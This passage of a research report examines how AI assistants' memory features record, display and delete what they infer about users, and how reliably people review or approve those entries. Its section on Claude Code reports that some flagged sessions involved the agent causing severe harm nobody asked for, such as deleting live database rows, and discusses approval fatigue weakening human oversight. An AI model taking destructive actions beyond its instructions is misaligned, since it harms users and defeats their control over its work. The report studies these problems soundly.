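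Some of the objections were about the direction of a score. The AI gave one participant a 5 ("like me") for wanting the power to make people do what he wants, but he had given himself a 2 ("not like me"). The AI's evidence was that he had enjoyed psychoanalysing the chatbot and provoking reactions from it. He admitted to the curiosity but said he wasn't trying to exploit anyone, and he saw the entry as an exaggeration of something true. He might well have approved "enjoys influencing people" without a number.

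A user who corrects a 6 to a 3 also hasn't said how they would trade that value off against others. The flat-hunter could correct the strength of "cares about quiet" and "wants a short commute", each on a six-point scale, without showing whether one matters twice as much as the other.

People seemed better at judging the AI's evidence than its conclusions. One participant had rated being wealthy at 5, but the AI rated it 2 for him, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He said the reasoning felt "super forced". He knew whether he had eaten the kebab, and he could see how little followed from it. This is a good reason to show users the evidence behind a value entry. The doctoral student had nothing similar to check, because the AI based his low score on a lack of evidence.

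### Claims judged one at a time

People can rate a profile as accurate overall even after rejecting many of its claims. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that reads a person's emails or screen and writes short claims about them, each with a confidence score. In one test, 18 people had it read their last 200 emails and then marked claims as right or wrong. They accepted only 76% of the claims from the full system, but then rated the accuracy of the claims as a whole at 6.47 out of 7 on average, between accurate and very accurate. The topic graph's 3.95 out of 5 may also be partly due to generous rating.

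The standard for each claim is again the user's verdict, and a rejection rate is not an error rate. If a is the share of claims that are right, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share that users reject is

(1 − a)c + af

A rejection rate of about 24% could mean that 24% of the claims were wrong and users caught every error without rejecting any correct claims. It could also mean that 40% were wrong, and that users caught half of those and rejected 7% of the correct claims. Distinguishing these cases would require claims already known to be wrong, and the test included none. At least one participant in the email test did convincingly catch an error, rejecting a fairly confident claim about his or her interests because the system had based it on a phishing email.

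Each person judged ten claims from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. One version could not look up relevant older claims, and the other could neither look them up nor revise them. People accepted 76% of the full system's claims and 73% and 74% of the cut-down versions' claims, and these differences from the full system were not significant. But when people ranked the outputs against each other, the full system won 62% of its comparisons and the others won 46% and 42%.

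Asking participants to compare sets of claims revealed a difference that asking whether each claim was right or wrong did not, probably because a claim can be true but useless. The paper's example is the claim that the user is using a computer. Participants also marked as correct a claim about valuing privacy and one about knowing that investments can lose money, both of which would be true of most adults. This result fits the theoretical argument for asking people to choose between options, although participants' choices may reflect how interesting the claims were as well as how accurate.

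If an assistant asked the user to check only the claims it was least sure of, the confidence scores in this study would have given little guidance about which claims needed checking. The paper reports that the scores were well calibrated, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the verdict, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17 on emails. A system that attached 76% confidence to every claim would have scored 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24), without distinguishing any claim from any other. The confidence scores were mostly too low, and rescaling them might make them more useful.

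A second test compared kinds of claim more directly, though with only five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. The system monitored their screens for five days, and they accepted 79% of its claims. They judged factual claims, such as where someone worked, with very little hesitation, and could name the website or message the system must have used. They felt conflicted about claims concerning values, skills and feelings, such as that a participant prioritized communicating with an adviser over other people, or that someone was unhappy at work. They found it harder to see why the system had made these claims. Their reactions ranged from amusement to feeling judged, and one person felt "so validated" by a claim about stress.

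Participants' unease about these claims shows that people find such entries harder to deal with, but they had marked all of them as correct. If the assistant had recorded only those marks, "unhappy at work" would have looked as certain as the employer's name.

### Choosing between two models of one's priorities

Lee et al. (2019) asked people to judge whole models of their priorities instead of sentences. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations that can use it. Sending each donation to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but the neediest recipients may be further away. At the time, 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. Twenty-three donors, recipients, volunteers and staff joined the study, and 15 completed all the individual sessions over a year.

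Each participant produced two models. For the first, they chose between pairs of possible recipients, and software inferred how much weight they gave each feature. For the second, they scored the features directly. The researchers then showed each participant both models, with examples of the decisions each would make, and the participant picked the one that better reflected their beliefs.

*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. Confidence is the weakest standard in these studies, since Cash and Oppenheimer found that people were about as sure of their weights where they were least accurate as they were elsewhere. The procedure has advantages over a memory summary, because participants saw an alternative model and could look at decisions as well as weights. But both models came from the participant's own answers, so no one had the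 chance to reject another person's model. Example decisions also help only where the two models disagree.

### Age, gender and education

For some traits, the user knows the right answer and can state it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, an early display of a network's internal model of its user, which they describe in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a known age, gender, education or social class, then trained simple classifiers to recognise each trait from Llama 2's internal activity as it processed the text. A panel beside the chat showed the current guesses and the confidence level of each.

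Nineteen people used the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its guesses for age, gender and education matched what they had reported about themselves 78% of the time. The researchers couldn't score social class because they hadn't asked about it. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because the group was so uniform. All 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. The dashboard's category for adults ran from 18 to 64, so a panel that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the actual dashboard was more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

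Participants caught errors. One man saw that the panel listed him as a woman, which explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The entry was wrong about him but apparently matched what the network was assuming, and he needed to know both things to understand the advice. Participants could also change a trait and ask for a new answer. When the same man set his social class to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day Maldives itinerary to eight days. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of wrong guesses participants caught, but it would be surprising if many people overlooked a mistake about their own gender.

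Ten participants said that their trust in the chatbot depended on whether its model of them was right. That is reasonable, but it could make entries that are already hard to check even harder to check. A user who sees her age and degree displayed correctly may be more inclined to believe "values independence" on the next line, although the system could easily be good at inferring background facts and bad at inferring values.

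Holmov and colleagues later read more traits from newer networks, but they checked the results against the networks' own answers, not with real users.

### Interests listed for advertisers

Users have been able to inspect advertising profiles for longer than chatbot memories, and many more people have judged them. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 963 American Facebook users opened the page that listed the interests and traits the company had inferred about them. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports that 59% called the list very or somewhat accurate and 27% called it not very or not at all accurate. These percentages include people who had no list. Among the 88% who had one, the figures are about 67% and 31%.

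Each user gave a single accuracy rating for a whole page of categories, and a third of users had 21 or more categories on theirs. Most of the favourable ratings were "somewhat" accurate, which could describe a list with two mistakes or ten. Users' feelings about the list may also have affected their ratings. Among people who thought their list inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it, compared with 48% of those who thought it accurate. Mistakes may have made people uncomfortable, or people who disliked the list may have been quicker to call it wrong.

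It was also unclear what some labels meant. Facebook gave 21% of users a "multicultural affinity", such as an affinity with African American or Hispanic culture. Of these users, 60% said they had a strong affinity with the group, and 57% said they belonged to it. Facebook defined the label to mean only that a person's activity aligned with a culture. A user could therefore accept or reject the label based on whether she belonged to the group, without judging Facebook's claim about her activity.

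Political labels allow a slightly better check, because the survey also asked people to describe their own politics. Facebook had labelled about half of the users, and 73% of those it labelled said the label described them very or somewhat accurately. Among those labelled, 20% of self-described liberals, 25% of conservatives and 36% of moderates said it didn't. Moderates may have objected more often because Facebook mislabelled more of them, since it could misplace a moderate in either direction. Their higher rate of objection therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the choice blindness experiments, in which people with opinions near the middle of the scale were less likely to notice that someone had altered their answers.

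## Audits of what memory features show users and what they leave out

Users can correct only the entries they can see. In the user studies, researchers asked participants to judge the inferences they were shown, but commercial assistants show only a selection that the company chooses. The flat-hunter might be able to reject "a short commute matters more than quiet", but she won't get the chance if the assistant infers it anew for each answer and displays only her job and her preference for top floors.

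### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude display

Since June 2026, ChatGPT's memory has depended mainly on a background synthesis of old chats, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". Users see only a summary of this synthesis, which OpenAI presents as a way to glean the highlights. According to OpenAI's help page, a detail might be missing from the summary because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for a summary, or comes from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The possible sources include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

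The flat-hunter can type a correction into a text field, or highlight a passage and correct that. She can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the matter less often but leaves the original source in place. Her reason for choosing it is hard to infer. If she chooses it for "likes top floors", the entry may be false, in which case ChatGPT should stop favouring top floors. Or the entry may be true and she is tired of hearing about it, in which case ChatGPT should keep favouring them without saying so.

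Some answers also come with a "Sources" list, which links to the chats, files or emails that ChatGPT drew on and lets her mark each one as relevant or not. The list is probably more useful for checking than the summary, because she can compare the evidence with an answer she has just received. But OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor that shaped the response.

Gemini users had less to look at until recently. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a list of saved information, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", in which users could add, edit or delete individual items. But Gemini was learning from much more than that list. Since January 2026, subscribers in the United States have been able to connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search through a setting that is off by default, according to Google's *Release Notes*. Learning from past chats is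 on by default, according to Google's guidance for Canadian users, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

In November 2026 Google added its own Memory summary. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the feature sorts personal details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit the text, remove details and view a history of changes. Google says the feature is limited to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account outside the United States.

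In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in her summary in English. She then typed an instruction to remove it. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. This would matter more if she had removed a wrong guess about an illness, since the assistant would presumably still retain the fact that the subject had come up.

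Errors can also spread from one product to another. Since March 2026, Gemini users have been able to paste a prompt into another assistant, copy the summary it writes about them and import that into Gemini. Google's *Make the switch* gives interests, a sibling's name and the place where someone grew up as examples of what carries over. If the first assistant has wrongly concluded that quiet matters little to the flat-hunter, and she doesn't notice that line while copying the summary, she will import the mistake into Gemini.

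Each topic in Claude's memory is at least actual stored text, whereas ChatGPT's summary paraphrases something the user can't open. In the audit described below, Claude's visible memory was the most complete of the five tested.

### How a liking becomes a requirement

OpenAI's announcement of dreaming includes a sample conversation about planning a trip to Singapore, in which ChatGPT's answer goes beyond the user's stored preferences. According to OpenAI's list of what ChatGPT already knows, the user enjoys wildlife photography, prefers hotels with strong air conditioning, and likes a quiet dinner better than a crowded bar. The sample answer makes air conditioning the "hard gate" for choosing a hotel and calls the requirement unusually strict. It also ranks the city's hawker centres (halls of food stalls) low, partly because the user supposedly dislikes cramped solo seating.

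ChatGPT may have drawn on other chats, so neither conclusion is necessarily wrong. But "prefers strong air conditioning" is a different claim from "won't accept a hotel without it", and a user who approved the preference in her memory summary would not have approved the rule. With the preference, she might still choose a hotel with weak air conditioning if it were cheap enough or close enough to the forest, while the rule would exclude that hotel whatever its other advantages.

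OpenAI's own classification also doesn't separate constraints from preferences. It divides preferences into instructions about how ChatGPT should respond, "personal preferences or constraints", and implicit preferences, such as wanting local suggestions because one lives near San Francisco. Its example of the second group is being vegetarian, which is a constraint for most vegetarians. A liking for quiet streets belongs to the same group, though most people would give up some quiet for a lower rent. A priority entry would show whether something is a constraint or a preference, and how strong the preference is.

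### Two thousand entries from real accounts

The largest body of evidence about what assistants write down is the 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries that Dash and colleagues collected. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their legal right to get a copy of their data and donated it. Sixty-five of them had memory entries. In the conversations where ChatGPT wrote any entries, it wrote one for about 9% of the messages.

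The finding that ChatGPT made 96% of the entries unasked may be an overestimate. The phrases the researchers list for their search are in English, but 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests in other languages. It would have to have missed a great many to change the overall finding.

About half of the entries (52%) contained something psychological, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. Dash and colleagues had a language model sort these into seven categories, and it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. Desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, or about 38% of all entries. Beliefs, which include values, how people see themselves and what they think is true of the world, appeared in 11% of the psychological entries, or about 6% of all entries.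 The paper's example of a belief is a user who relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. Since values are only part of this category, entries such as "values independence" must have been rare.

Another finding was that about 7% of the old entries contained specially protected information, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such information unless the user asked. Users could at least find these entries in the old list. OpenAI says some details are "unsuitable" for the new summary. If the new system still learns protected information but leaves it out of the summary, users won't be able to check some of what they would most want to check.

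### Grounded entries and true ones

The paper's figure of 84% for entries grounded in what users wrote sounds like an accuracy rate, but it comes from counting words. For each entry, the researchers calculated what fraction of its words also appeared in the user's side of the record. The average depended heavily on how much of the record they searched:

| Text searched for the entry's words | Average overlap |
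|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, with earlier memory entries from the conversation | 70% |
| The user's whole history, with all earlier memory entries | 84% |

Some of this increase must be due to chance, since a longer history contains more words of every kind. The wider searches also count ChatGPT's earlier entries as support for its later ones. If ChatGPT once wrongly recorded that the flat-hunter prefers busy streets, a second entry repeating the mistake would overlap perfectly with the first.

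A second test used a language model to check whether each entry followed from the conversation. The model classified 77% of the entries as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. This is better evidence than word overlap, but it still compares the entries with the chat rather than with the person.

The judge's rating of whether an entry is supported may not match whether the entry is true. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess that could be wrong, like the inference from the heavy metal tickets. Another user asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file, and ChatGPT recorded the user's name. The name was probably right, but the judge rated the entry unsupported because it didn't have access to the file.

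An entry can be grounded and true but still leave out something important. A third user wanted cheap meal suggestions that would give him more energy. Dash and colleagues quote the resulting entry, which records that he wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. He would probably approve it because it is accurate, but it omits "cheap", the only hint of what he would give up for a better diet. An assistant using the entry a month later could therefore recommend expensive food, such as salmon.

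These entries all come from the older system of saved memories, in which each entry was based on a particular message. Dreaming draws on many conversations at once, so there may be no single message to compare a statement with. The proportions could be quite different now. Some participants in Yun and colleagues' interviews caught bad reasoning by recalling what they had said that led to a given line, which would also be harder with Dreaming.

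### What specific questions brought out

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had saved about users, but could not tell whether it had any other information about them. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested this by controlling what they told the assistants. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, ranging from birth dates and relatives to illnesses and tastes, and gave them unusual details that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. Each invented user mentioned these details in about 13 conversations while asking for help with ordinary tasks, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

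The researchers did this in June and July 2026 on free accounts with five products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and looked for the attributes in three ways. They read whatever list the product displayed, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

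| Product | On the visible list | Revealed by the general question | Revealed by specific questions | Found in any of these ways | Share of those found that the list showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 | 49% |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 65% |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 | 0% |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 0% |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 81% |

Jarin and colleagues report an average gap of about 20% of the 83 attributes between what specific questions revealed and what the visible list showed. That average describes none of the products well. ChatGPT listed half of what it had kept, Claude listed most of it, and Gemini and Copilot listed nothing.

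Asking the assistant is a poor substitute for a list. The general question that companies' documentation recommends revealed fewer attributes than the list did for ChatGPT, and far fewer for Claude. Specific questions revealed more, but inconsistently. Across the two invented people and repeated runs, ChatGPT revealed 59 attributes in reply to specific questions, but only 35% of its individual replies gave the right detail. A user who asked once and got nothing would often have been wrong to conclude that nothing was stored. Copilot denied having one user's date of birth, then supplied it when the request was reworded.

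Specific questions also require the user to know what to ask. She might ask whether the assistant remembers her birthday, but she is unlikely to ask whether it has estimated how much extra rent she would pay for a quiet home.

The audit doesn't show how many such estimates the assistants held, because it covered only attributes the invented user had stated. It therefore measures the first of the two hops that Monteiro and colleagues describe, extracting stated facts, but not the second, drawing conclusions from them. Most of the 83 attributes would count as fact entries, and some as preferences. The visible share of inferred priorities and values could be lower, since the user never typed them, but the study has no data on this.

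The tests used only two invented people, and the products have since changed. Google launched Gemini's Memory summary about four months after the tests ended, so the zero in the table does not describe Gemini today. The tests also overlapped with the rollout of dreaming, which OpenAI gave to paying users first and promised to free users over the following weeks. The free ChatGPT accounts may therefore have been on the old design, the new one or both in turn. The figures are better evidence that a visible list can be badly incomplete than of how the products perform now.

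### What survived deletion

A user who finds a wrong entry may delete it instead of correcting it. Jarin and colleagues tested the most drastic version of this by deleting both the chats and the saved memory, waiting 48 hours, and asking the specific questions again. The table compares the replies with those from the earlier stage, when only the chats had been deleted.

| Product | Replies with the right detail, chats deleted | Replies with the right detail, saved memory deleted too |
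|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 10% | under 1% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Gemini and Claude on this test, although Gemini revealed a few details in reply to other prompts. Deletion made hardly any difference for Copilot. ChatGPT could still answer about three-quarters as often as before, and it still gave details of a bowel disease, drug use, a visa approval and an estrangement from parents.

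The waiting period may explain part of this. OpenAI says deletions take time to spread through its systems. When a user turns off ChatGPT's access to her chat history, what it had learned from those chats is due for deletion within 30 days. The audit shows what a user would find two days after deleting everything, and a test a month later might have gone better. But a user who checks after two days could still be misled about whether her deletion worked.

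Deleting one mistaken conclusion should be harder still. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something completely to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it and every other place it appears, including files and connected apps. The flat-hunter could do that for "works in Leeds". But a conclusion such as "quiet counts twice as much as a short commute" may come from a dozen chats about different flats, none of which states it. Unless she deletes them all, ChatGPT could reach the same conclusion again. Typing a correction is more promising, because it adds a statement from her that contradicts the inference.

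The tests with Ellis's two cats and the invented attributes cannot show whether correcting a priority works, because success in both meant that the assistant could no longer repeat a fact. Correcting a priority succeeds only if the assistant's recommendations change, and an assistant could easily repeat the user's new wording while still ranking the flats as before.

### Taking the page for the whole

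OpenAI says on a help page that its summary is incomplete, but someone looking at the tidy profile in her settings could easily take it for all the information the assistant has about her. Ellis, a technology reviewer, did not test enough to show that Gemini's Memory summary lets users check "exactly what Gemini knows", as she writes. She looked for a fact she had just supplied and found it. To test completeness, she would have had to look for things Gemini had picked up without her telling it to, including from her connected apps.

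Users have also had trouble learning when these features change. ChatGPT began to draw on all past chats in April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that the closest thing to an official announcement he could find was a Twitter post. Someone used to checking the list of saved memories would have had no reason to think that it now covered only part of what ChatGPT used.

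A user who reads ten correct lines and assumes they are the whole user model may stop looking for the cause of bad recommendations, or may blame the selection of flats available.

### Which kinds of entry reach the page

The products' categories and examples, together with Dash and colleagues' entries, show roughly which kinds of entry users can see.

| Kind of entry | How far products display it | What tends to stay implicit |
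|---|---|---|
| Fact | Widely: home, work, relatives, pets | Facts from chats or apps that the summary omits |
| Preference | Widely: foods, hobbies, travel | The alternative that the user likes less |
| Priority | Seldom, and without a weight | Almost all of it, until an answer reveals it |
| Value | Occasionally, as a belief or goal | How the value ranks against others |
| Scope condition | Mostly when the user adds one | When an ordinary preference stops applying |

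Facts and simple preferences may dominate partly because companies can test them. OpenAI describes three aims for memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. It can test each against a definite right answer, for example by checking whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. There is no equally simple test of whether ChatGPT has correctly inferred how much extra commuting time a user would accept for more quiet, so developers building a system to do well on such tests have less reason to make it record that trade-off.

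Users do see the effects of a hidden priority. If the Singapore traveller reads that air conditioning is a strict requirement, she can object immediately, with an actual hotel in mind. But ChatGPT doesn't always explain its recommendations this openly. If it left out hotels with weak air conditioning without saying so, she would have no way to tell from the answer that it had applied this requirement.

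Scope conditions are a partial exception, because the products let users write them. OpenAI's summary page accepts instructions about which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when, but these limit when the assistant mentions something, not when a preference holds. The example closest to a preference on Google's older help page, "Always give me vegetarian recipes", allows no exceptions. A user who cooks for a meat-eating father on Sundays would have to think of that exception herself and type it in, since nothing on the page would prompt her to.

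## Field evidence on how often people review and how often they simply approve

Users can add exceptions to an assistant's profile of them only if they open it. No company that runs a major assistant appears to have published how many users open, edit or delete what it stores about them, so the evidence has to come from small studies, surveys and records of similar decisions, such as approving a coding agent's commands or accepting cookies.

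### Who looks at an assistant's memory

Most memory entries appear without the user having any reason to look at them. ChatGPT made about 95% of the 7,051 memory updates in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) without the user asking, close to the 96% that Dash and colleagues found. Some users don't know there is anything to check. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some thought an assistant's memory ended with the conversation, and one was unsure whether a memory function existed.

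People can leave settings unused even when they are a click away. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), none of the ten participants looked for the memory and training controls behind the profile icon. When a panel displayed the controls, eight explored them and five used at least one.

Deleting chats is more common, at least among people whose chats are sensitive. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support and showed each of them four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the option to delete a conversation, 46% said they had used it for such chats. They may have done so for privacy or to avoid being reminded of the conversation, so this figure doesn't show how many had ever corrected a wrong entry.

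Two other studies come close to measuring how often users review what an AI remembers about them, but neither reports a rate. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases in which people had wanted an AI to forget something, but they recruited only people who had had that experience. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked ChatGPT users whether they knew about its memory and planned to remove anything from it, but the paper doesn't report the answers. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026), OpenAI said that its old list of memories "often became stale" and relied on users to manage updates, so presumably many users didn't update it.

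The best counts come from an experiment with coding assistants. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, had 132 people build two rental websites with an AI agent, which took about two hours. A third of them had an automatic memory modelled on those of ChatGPT and Claude. They could read a summary of it and ask for changes in the chat. Over four sessions, they looked at the memory an average of 7.3 times and took less than one action to change it. Another third used a system that showed them proposed memories for review, and they averaged 70.3 viewing actions and 25.3 control actions, which included both edits and simple approvals. Prompting people made them more active, but the counts don't show how much of the activity was careful review. The entries were instructions such as "commit messages should be concise", which are easier to judge than a claim about one's values.

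The same experiment shows that a lack of corrections doesn't mean people are satisfied. After each session, participants rated how closely each stored item matched what they wanted, from 1 to 5, and could type a better version. Nine people rated every item below 5 in all four sessions but never typed a correction.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Much better records exist for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (March 2026) repeats an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic attributes such rates to "approval fatigue", its term for the habit of simply approving requests.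 The rise could also have happened because Claude proposed fewer bad commands or because the mix of users still answering the prompts changed.

To test how carefully people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also knew they were in a test environment where no real project was at risk. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked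 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. This seems to become more common with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, suggests that this reflects growing trust, though some people may simply have got round to changing the settings to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

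The 97% figure is a poor guide to how people would treat a page about themselves, because approving a permission request differs from reviewing a profile. A developer can look up what a command does, but the flat-hunter can't look up whether quiet matters twice as much to her as a short commute. A permission request also stops the work until the developer answers, and may be one of hundreds that day. The flat-hunter can ignore a memory summary without delaying anything, so a wrong entry is more likely to survive because she never opens the page than because she approves it in a hurry. If she does open it, she will probably find it more interesting than a list of shell commands.

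The plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work are a better comparison. Users reject 39% of them. Like a profile, a plan is a readable account of what the user seems to want, and she sees it while she still has the task in mind. Users may reject a plan only to refine it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. But it does show that people who approve nearly every command still reject many plans.

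### What people accept without reading

Research on consent has tested more directly whether people read what they agree to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a social network that did not exist. A quick-join button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at normal speed, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The researchers concluded that 98% had missed these clauses. Students who declined the terms spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed.

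Chatbot users seem to behave similarly. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 Americans, who said they seldom read privacy policies. A memory summary is far shorter and is about the reader, so more people would probably read it.

Cookie banners show how much the design of a request affects the answer. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banners that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% would actively allow third-party cookies if every option were off by default. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested eight designs on 40 people as they browsed. Removing the reject button from the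 first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20. The layout can hardly have changed people's views on tracking that much. An assistant that offers a large "Looks right" button and hides the edit option would probably also collect more approvals, even if its entries were no more accurate.

An entry that stays in place unless the user removes it is also a default, and people tend to keep defaults. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of those who joined the company after the change, 86% took part in the plan, compared with 49% of those who had joined in the year before, even though the earlier group had more time to sign up. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the contribution rate and fund the company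 had chosen for them.

Keeping a default doesn't always mean agreeing with it. Most interviewees in *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?* (2023) hadn't known they could stop OpenAI from training its models on their chats. At the time, the easier of the two ways to opt out also turned off their chat history, which several wanted to keep. Similarly, the flat-hunter might leave "likes top floors" in her profile because she has never seen it, or because she expects deleting it to cause another problem.

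### Three reasons for a high approval rate

Suppose the flat-hunter opens her memory summary and approves all ten entries. The log records ten approvals whether the entries were all right, she didn't look at them, or she read every line but couldn't tell whether "quiet counts twice as much as a short commute" was true.

Even if 22% of Claude Code's commands were dangerous, users who caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, and never rejected a safe one would reject only about 3% of all commands (0.22 × 0.136 = 0.03) and still approve 97%. The true share of dangerous commands is surely much lower than 22%.

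A 200-word summary takes about 45 seconds to read at normal speed, so a user who approves it after five seconds can't have read it all. A longer delay proves less, because she may have left the page open while doing something else.

Planted errors test whether people can recognize mistakes. Suppose a company changed "Works in Leeds" to "Works in Glasgow" and "twice as much" to "half as much" in a copy of the summary that the assistant didn't use. If the flat-hunter approved both, she probably wasn't reading. If she rejected Glasgow but approved "half as much", she was reading but couldn't judge the priority. Anthropic's experiment had only one planted error per person, so it can't fully separate inattention from inability to judge. But testers are unlikely to forget what a dangerous command looks like during a session, so if the fall from 17% to 5% is a real effect of repetition, inattention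 is the more likely cause.

Testing users by planting false priorities could change the priorities the test is supposed to measure. In the choice blindness experiments, people who accepted a false answer sometimes moved towards it afterwards. Planting a false workplace is safer, but a user who catches it has shown only that they are paying attention.

A company can test the entries themselves by checking whether users' later choices contradict them. If the flat-hunter approves "quiet counts twice as much" and then spends three months choosing flats on loud streets near her office, either the entry was wrong or she has changed her mind. To allow for changes of mind, the company could compare approved entries with similar ones that it randomly chose not to show for review. If users later contradicted both groups equally often, their approval added no information. Counting only the entries that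 users go back and edit would be a weaker test, because people edit so little.

### When approving quickly is reasonable

Fixing an error that soon becomes obvious may take less time than reviewing carefully to prevent it. Suppose the flat-hunter needs five seconds to read and consider "Works in Leeds", and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. If it is, her next list of flats will be in the wrong city, and she will spend 30 seconds fixing the mistake. Checking the entry saves her three seconds on average (10% of 30) but takes five, so she would do better to approve it and wait for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour when they interviewed 12 developers before designing their system. Ten of them inspected the code an agent had written only when the results were wrong.

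This argument holds for most everyday facts and for simple preferences, such as top floors or heavy metal. Errors here tend to produce visibly odd suggestions that the user can trace and correct. The argument fails for facts and constraints where the first mistake could be serious, such as a nut allergy. Coding agents carry the same risk. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

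The argument is also weak for priorities, values and scope conditions, because their errors often stay hidden. If the assistant gives too much weight to quiet, the flat-hunter sees a list of quiet flats and never learns about the ones it left out. If there is a 20% chance of this mistake, and it would waste ten hours on pointless viewings, a check that always caught it would save her two hours on average. But if she is as likely to approve a wrong weight as a right one, reading the entry more slowly saves her no time, so she has good reason to approve it quickly too, even though she may not notice the mistake later.

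## Experiments with interfaces that make corrections informative

To check the entry "quiet counts twice as much as a short commute", an assistant could show the flat-hunter two flats that this entry and the most likely alternative would rank differently, and ask which she prefers. She can answer that question even though she can't judge the weight itself. Researchers have tried this and several other ways of learning more from a correction. Most help to some degree, though some systems accept a correction and then behave much as before.

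### A choice between two flats

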